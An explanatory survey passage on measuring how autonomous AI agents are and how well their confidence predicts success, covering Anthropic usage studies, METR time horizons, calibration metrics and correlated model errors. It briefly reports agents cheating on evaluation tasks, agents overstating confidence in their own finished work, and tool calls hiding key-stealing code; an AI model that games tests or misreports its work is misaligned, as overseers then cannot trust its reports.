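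The method also can't show how an agent behaves in use. A requirement for human approval gets the same score whether staff read every request or approve them all without reading. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and say it may depend on which actions require approval. The score also stays the same if the developer replaces the model with a much better one. Code inspection therefore measures permitted autonomy and reveals little about the other kinds. It did show that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, so a framework's developers may set the permissions of many agents they never see.

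### What agents do in use

Usage records contain evidence of how much autonomy agents exercise, and few organisations have as many of these records as the companies that run the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used two sources for its February 2026 study. Records from Claude Code, its coding agent, let the researchers follow whole sessions, but covered only one product, used mostly for programming. Requests from other companies' software covered thousands of different uses, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by the model) and couldn't link them into sessions.

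Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests may be because the number of users doubled and people returned to narrower work projects after the holidays.

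The rise was smooth, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the cause was not only better models but also users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. A faster model shortens turns and a harder task lengthens them, so turn length reflects several changes at once. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

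New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Experienced users therefore give the agent more autonomy if it is measured by automatic approval, but less if it is measured by how rarely they interrupt. Anthropic explains that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

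That explanation is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Experienced users may also choose harder tasks, as Anthropic points out. And people who never came to trust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the increase in automatic approval could come from these people leaving rather than from users changing their minds.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

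For the other companies' software, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores:

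| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. High risk and high autonomy rarely occurred together. The uses that scored above 6 for autonomy included sorting customer-service requests, which is close to the refund agent's job. Claude judged that 73% of tool calls involved a person in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Anthropic's staff found that Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none.

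Anthropic didn't define each point on the two scales, and treats the scores as better for comparing actions than for judging a single action. That makes them closer to ranks than to measurements, and the group averages are weaker for it, because averaging assumes that the steps between scores are equal. The large differences in the table are probably meaningful, but a difference between 7.5 and 7.7 may not be.

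The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists. It covers one company's models over a few months. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Jobs with many small steps, such as file edits, count for more than jobs with few. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

A later report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Osmani, it found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions while Claude did about 80% of the execution. Separating planning from execution resembles the older division of automation by function. It describes exercised autonomy better than a single figure could, because an agent may carry out nearly all the work and still decide little.

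### How long a task could an agent do alone?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how autonomous an agent could be by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

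METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. The agent then attempts every task six times, with no person to help it. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. A curve of this kind has the form:

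p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of k. An agent with a long horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks. If h is five hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks of 75 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about three minutes.

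The three-minute figure comes only from the formula, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

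The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person would take to do it. METR says explicitly that a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean an agent can run unattended for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A turn in Claude Code, by contrast, is measured in elapsed time. If the refund agent took 40 seconds over a claim that takes staff 15 minutes, its turn would last 40 seconds, but the task would count as 15 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed would halve the turn and leave the horizon unchanged. A turn can also be long because the agent is stuck in a loop and achieving nothing.

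Anthropic compared METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no people and no real consequences, but concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The conclusion may be right, but the gap between the two numbers is no evidence for it. The smooth growth in turn length is better evidence. Even so, most operators would not want an agent to work unchecked on a task it completes only half the time.

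Results from real work also suggest that test horizons overstate what agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Estimates converted from general benchmark scores into METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios are rough because they depend on the conversion. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can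 check.

Unlike a rung on a ladder, a time horizon has a real unit, but it measures how long tasks take people rather than how hard they are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore better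 established than the horizon of any particular model.

A horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in how often the agent succeeds. METR's example is an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knows only the horizon can't tell which group a new task belongs to, so they need an estimate for that task.

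## How is confidence in one answer measured?

Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim for a $45 pair of shoes. Its record shows that it gets 90% of decisions right, but the shop wants to know whether this refusal is likely to be among the other 10%. An estimate can come from the probabilities the model computes for its own words, the confidence it states when asked, how often it gives the same answer when asked again, or a second model's judgement. To find out whether any of these estimates is reliable, the shop has to compare it with whether the agent's decisions turn out to be right. Confidence is harder to estimate for a task with many steps, since an early mistake can affect everything after it.

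### Scoring confidence on 100 refunds

Suppose staff check 100 past decisions and find 90 right and 10 wrong. Two versions of the agent, A and B, made these decisions but reported different confidence in them. A reported 95% every time. B reported 99% on 80 decisions, of which 79 were right, and 60% on the other 20, of which 11 were right.

Confidence is calibrated if, among all decisions given confidence p, a share p turn out right:

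Pr(right | confidence = p) = p

To measure how far an agent is from this, researchers usually sort its decisions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then take the gap between average confidence and the share of right decisions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |rₖ − cₖ|

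Here nₖ is the number of decisions in bin k, rₖ is the share that are right, cₖ is their average confidence and N is the total number of decisions. Agent A's decisions all fall in one bin, so its error is |0.90 − 0.95| = 0.05. Agent B's error is 0.8 × |0.9875 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.012.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

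Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0. Agent A's score is (90 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.0925. Nearly all of that comes from the ten errors it made at 95% confidence. Agent B's score is (79 × 0.01² + 1 × 0.99² + 11 × 0.4² + 9 × 0.6²) / 100, or about 0.060.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

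AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

With 90 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, there are 900 pairs. All of Agent A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Agent B ranks 711 pairs correctly, ties 178 and gets 11 backwards, which gives 800 / 900, or 0.89.

Now add an Agent C, which gives 90% every time. Since it is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated.

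| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 95% always | 99% or 60% | 90% always |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0925 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Errors found by reviewing 20 decisions | 2 on average | 9 | 2 on average |

Agent C's confidence doesn't help staff choose what to review, because every decision gets the same number. With Agent B, staff can review the 20 decisions at 60% and find nine of the ten errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness of constant forecasts and points to a way of splitting the Brier score that shows it. The score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For Agent C that is 0 − 0 + 0.09. For Agent B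 it is 0.0005 − 0.0306 + 0.09, so B's better score comes entirely from separating easy cases from hard ones.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. If Agent B halved every number it gave, its AUROC would stay at 0.89 while its calibration error rose to 0.44. A good ranking is enough for a shop that only wants to decide which claims to review first, but the shop needs calibrated probabilities to estimate the average cost of an unreviewed decision.

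The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent reports 92% confidence on 50 decisions and gets 49 right, then reports 98% on another 50 and gets 41 right. Its confidence is higher where it does worse. With ten bins, all 100 decisions fall into the top bin and the error is 0.05, the same as Agent A's, but with twenty bins it is 0.11. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that the error can look low when a model gives nearly the same confidence to everything and that confidence is close to its average accuracy, so the paper also plots the whole distribution of confidence.

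### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so using these probabilities to measure confidence takes almost no extra computation where the provider releases them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Long answers therefore have low probabilities even when each token is likely. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. In the example, that average converts back to a probability of 0.95. They say the correction works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

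A more basic problem remains after averaging, because the score measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the decision is. An agent that is certain of the decision may still split its probability between "We can't refund this order" and "This order isn't eligible for a refund". The shop could avoid this by making the agent end with a single word, "approve" or "refuse", and reading the probability of that word.

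Müller and colleagues tested this method on multiple-choice questions, using open models from five providers. Many models tuned to follow instructions gave nearly all the probability to one option on almost every question, whether or not that option was right. Results for models that write out their reasoning first differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became similarly concentrated. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as before tuning, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't inspect the training.

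An operator can also measure confidence by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of the word "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this P(True). On short questions, it worked better when the model also saw several of its other attempts. The method takes one more short request and requires access to token probabilities, which OpenAI didn't release for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests.

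An operator can get stated confidence from any model by asking for a number, but that number is often nearly constant. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in the instruction-tuned models they tested, and slightly better results in some reasoning models.

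Some of the missing information exists inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. The direction in the activations that carries this estimate is almost unrelated to the direction that determines the confidence the model states. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence follows the internal estimate reduced calibration error, but only someone who runs the model can do this.

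Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". The shop could present the agent's refund decision as a colleague's proposal before asking for a number. That would probably bring average confidence closer to the agent's actual accuracy. It might not help staff find the errors, though, because lowering every number equally leaves the decisions in the same order, even though it can improve both calibration error and the Brier score.

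### Asking the same question again

An operator can also run the same request several times and count how often the most common answer appears. If the refund agent refuses the shoe claim in eight runs out of ten, its agreement is 80%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the shop has to stop each run before the payment step to avoid refunding the same claim more than once.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement between runs is related to correctness, using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 runs per question. The two were related in every test, but only weakly. On hard multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in 77% of cases. These high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, and a shop that released every high-agreement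 decision from the model would accept errors at close to that rate. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

Ding repeated the test on Claude models newer than GPT-4.1 (2025), running each of 48 questions ten times. Answers with high agreement across runs were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. The samples are small, but the most consistent model was again not the most accurate.

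Müller and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about agreement. Of the four signals they compared on long scientific answers, only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict with Ding's results. Müller and colleagues had the models reason at length and judge each answer option separately as correct or incorrect, so confident rejections of wrong options count as successes. In most tests, Ding did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When Ding did ask GPT-4.1 mini for it, the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Agreement therefore seems more informative when the model works through the problem again in each run, but an operator would have to check this on the task at hand.

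Part of the agreement in Ding's tests came from the order of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions, and both models chose option D less often than chance whatever it contained. A low temperature can also produce agreement regardless of whether the answer is correct. Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical answers at temperature zero, which would count as 100% agreement even if the answer were wrong.

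Counting identical answers is simple when the agent must write "approve" or "refuse", but free text needs a way to recognise two wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, does this in three steps. The operator samples several answers, usually ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the operator computes the entropy of the groups:

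SE = −Σ P(g) ln P(g)

P(g) is the probability of meaning g. In the simplest version, it is the share of answers with that meaning. Suppose the refund agent writes ten differently worded replies, seven approving the claim and three refusing it. Entropy over wordings would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Entropy over meanings would be −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If all ten replies approved the claim, entropy over meanings would be 0 however they were worded.

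Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). This ranking may not hold for current models, because the models tested were small or mid-sized ones from 2023 and P(True) was already improving with model size.

Sampling answers and comparing their meanings both take extra computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers; ten answers make 45 pairs. The grouping can also be too fine. In one case, the method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. For agents, the grouping can be too coarse, because replies with similar meanings may have different consequences. "We'll return your $45" and "We'll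 credit you $45" could easily be grouped together, although only one sends money to the customer's bank.

Low semantic entropy doesn't always indicate knowledge. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that tuned models may produce little variety even when uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and doesn't detect errors that a model has learned and repeats. If the refund agent always miscounts the return period in the same way, all ten replies will agree and semantic entropy will be zero.

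### When two models make the same mistake

Asking a second model can catch an error that the first one repeats, but only if the second model fails on different cases. It takes one more request. Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident reviewers, for example, used the same model as the agents they reviewed.

Suppose some customers falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. The refund agent believes 10% of these false claims, and a second model believes 5%. How often do both believe the same one? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

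both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the second model is wrong only where the first is also wrong, both accept 5%, and the first model catches none of the second's mistakes. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the shop can't tell from each model's separate record how much protection the pair gives.

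Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used to grade others overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

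Many operators try to avoid this by choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowers the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the shop's example, the share of false claims that both models accept would fall only from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the researchers' own tests, which used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations, that share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose slightly with another. Choosing a more accurate checker usually helps more than choosing one from a different family.

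Adding more models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much independent information as two votes.

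The causes of shared errors may include similar training data, common misconceptions and a wrong option that looks attractive. In an agent, the harness can also cause shared errors. For example, two models that read the same outdated delivery record will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, even if their training was very different.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without needing the right answers. The shop asks each model separately whether "the parcel arrived" and whether "the parcel did not arrive". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. In their tests, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing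 it is weak evidence that they are right.

### Ambiguous requests and missing knowledge

A customer who ordered two pairs of shoes writes, "I'd like a refund for the shoes." Only one pair is still within the return period. Another customer names the exact pair, but the agent can't find the shop's rule for shoes bought with a gift card. The agent might report 60% confidence in both cases, although it should respond to them differently. In the first case, it should ask which pair the customer means. In the second, that question would waste the customer's time, and the agent should search for the rule or hand the claim to staff.

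Lin and colleagues call uncertainty from ambiguity or chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty from missing knowledge "epistemic", and add that agents also face unreliable tools:

| Cause of uncertainty | Refund example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The customer doesn't specify which pair | Ask the customer |
| Missing knowledge | The agent lacks the gift-card rule | Search, or hand over to staff |
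| Unreliable tool | The courier's site gives two delivery dates | Query it again or check another source |

In theory, entropy can separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. If many equally plausible versions of a model each divide their probability between "approve" and "refuse", the request is probably ambiguous. If each version gives one answer a high probability but the versions disagree, their training data didn't settle the question. An operator normally has only one version of a model, so there is no disagreement to measure. The calculation then treats all the uncertainty as ambiguity in the request, even when the model lacks a fact.

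A more practical method, which Lin and colleagues include in their review, compares answers across clarified versions of the request. Suppose the agent approves the shoe claim in half its runs and refuses it in the rest, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The shop rewrites the request once for each pair the customer might mean, then runs both versions repeatedly. If the agent always approves one version and always refuses the other, the entropy within each is zero, and the ambiguity explains all of the 0.69. If the agent still splits evenly on both, the ambiguity explains none of the entropy, and asking the customer which pair they meant won't help. This method takes even more runs than measuring agreement, and somebody has to think of the possible readings first.

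### How well calibrated are current models?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the company tuned them on human feedback, but appeared badly overconfident afterwards. Raising the temperature to 2.5 when computing the probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that change turns 99% confidence into 86%. The researchers explain that this kind of training pushes a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward, and warn that heavier training might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

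Tuning still harms calibration in many open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six recent open models before and after tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points, and by another 2.7 with the usual chat format. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that untuned models are calibrated over meanings as well as single tokens, and that both tuning and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration.

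Almost everyone now uses tuned models, and their calibration varies widely. "Overconfident" no longer describes the leading ones well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place and time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

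A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, close to the best models. The volunteer got only 70.5% of answers right, though, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given their own overall accuracy as the forecast for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was about half that baseline, while Gemini's was 28% below its own, so the volunteer seems to have been better at telling which answers were wrong. One volunteer is too few to say much about people in general.

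Difficulty affects calibration at least as much as the choice of model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average but 79% accurate. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but mostly underconfident on easy science questions. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Life tables gave the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models gave 34% on average when the true figure was under 10%. Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the others.

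An agent that is well calibrated on ordinary refunds may therefore be poorly calibrated on difficult ones, where the shop most needs a warning. The same level of confidence may also mean different things in different models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a young author's answer. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong, but average confidence differed consistently between models. The task is narrow, but it gives the shop another reason to measure again after changing the model.

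ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was extremely overconfident in a test at the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had it choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its forecasts for the 87 suitable problems averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.093. Choosing problems with high forecasts probably widened the gap between forecasts and results, because it favours problems whose forecasts are too high.

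The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use the forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but ratings of 75% or higher greatly overstated the chance of success.

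## Can an agent tell whether a long task will succeed?

The refund agent takes six steps to settle a claim and can state its confidence at each one, but the shop mainly wants to know whether the final decision will be right. Multiplying the six confidences can give an estimate that is far off, even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. The agent can instead estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, and researchers have tested such estimates before, during and after the work.

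### Why step confidences don't multiply

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using a two-step task that depends on one toss of a fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% confidence for each is calibrated. Multiplying the two estimates gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25%, but the task can never succeed.

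The difference comes from the correlation ρ between the two steps' outcomes. The formula for two models making the same mistake applies here too, with p₁ and p₂ as the steps' chances of success:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for ρ = 1, 0.25 for ρ = 0, and 0 for ρ = −1.

In longer tasks, the correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine the answer. The chain rule of probability does, provided that one failed step makes the whole task fail:

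Pr(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qₖ is the probability that step k succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The product of these probabilities is the probability that all the steps succeed, even if the steps depend on one another. Using each step's ordinary success rate instead can give the wrong answer unless the steps are independent.

Suppose each of the refund agent's six steps is right 97% of the time, and 90% of its decisions are right. Multiplying the step rates gives only 0.97⁶, or 83%, because it doesn't account for errors that cluster in the same decision. In 100 decisions, the agent takes 600 steps and gets 18 wrong. If those errors fell in 18 different decisions, 82 decisions would be right, but if they all fall in ten decisions, 90 are right. Errors cluster when one causes the next. An agent that misreads the customer's message may look up the wrong order and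 then check the wrong delivery record. Counting only cases where all earlier steps were right, each step succeeds about 98.3% of the time on average, and 0.983⁶ is about 0.90.

Clustering also appears in tests. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models work through chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the subtasks' success rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would pass, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. The researchers think the rest is because a model that handles the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later parts too, but they don't measure how much each cause contributes.

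Lin and colleagues avoid that grading problem in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%.

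An agent's stated confidence adds another error, often in the opposite direction. If the refund agent states 99% confidence at every step, the product is 94%, which is too high, whereas multiplying the steps' true success rates gives a figure that is too low. Lin and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions, but 0.36 to 0.53 when they multiplied its confidences to predict whether it would get all four right.

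Retries break the simple product as well, because a failed step no longer has to ruin the task. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that can try each of k steps up to r times:

Pr(task succeeds) = [1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ᵏ

With two tries per step, the refund agent's success rate would rise from 83% to 99.5%. This estimate assumes that the agent notices every failure and that its second try is independent of its first. An agent that misunderstands a refund rule will probably misunderstand it again on the second try.

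Some steps are also unsafe to repeat. Conventional payment software can recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent writes its request again each time, so the old key may not match. If the refund agent retries a payment that had already gone through, it could pay the customer twice.

An agent that repairs its mistake may still fail the task. Lin and colleagues examined what happened after the first wrong step in each ALFWorld run. Qwen3.5-9B got back to where it had been in 60% of these runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 63%, but they completed the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps used on repairs, since each run was limited to 50 steps.

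### Estimates before, during and after the work

An agent could instead estimate the whole task's chance of success directly. Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers were overconfident about finished work, also had separate agents make these estimates before and during the work. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software repairs that require changes to about four files on average.

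Before the agent started, the estimators could read the task and the existing code. While it worked, they saw what it had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After it finished, they saw the final change, and either judged whether it was correct or searched it for bugs before giving an estimate. They could never run the code or its tests. The table gives the average estimate and, in brackets, the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures.

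| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
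| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Nearly all the average estimates are too high. Estimates fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the work succeeded or failed, so the drop was not a sign that agents had recognised trouble. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17% for work that was three-quarters done and 61% for the finished change.

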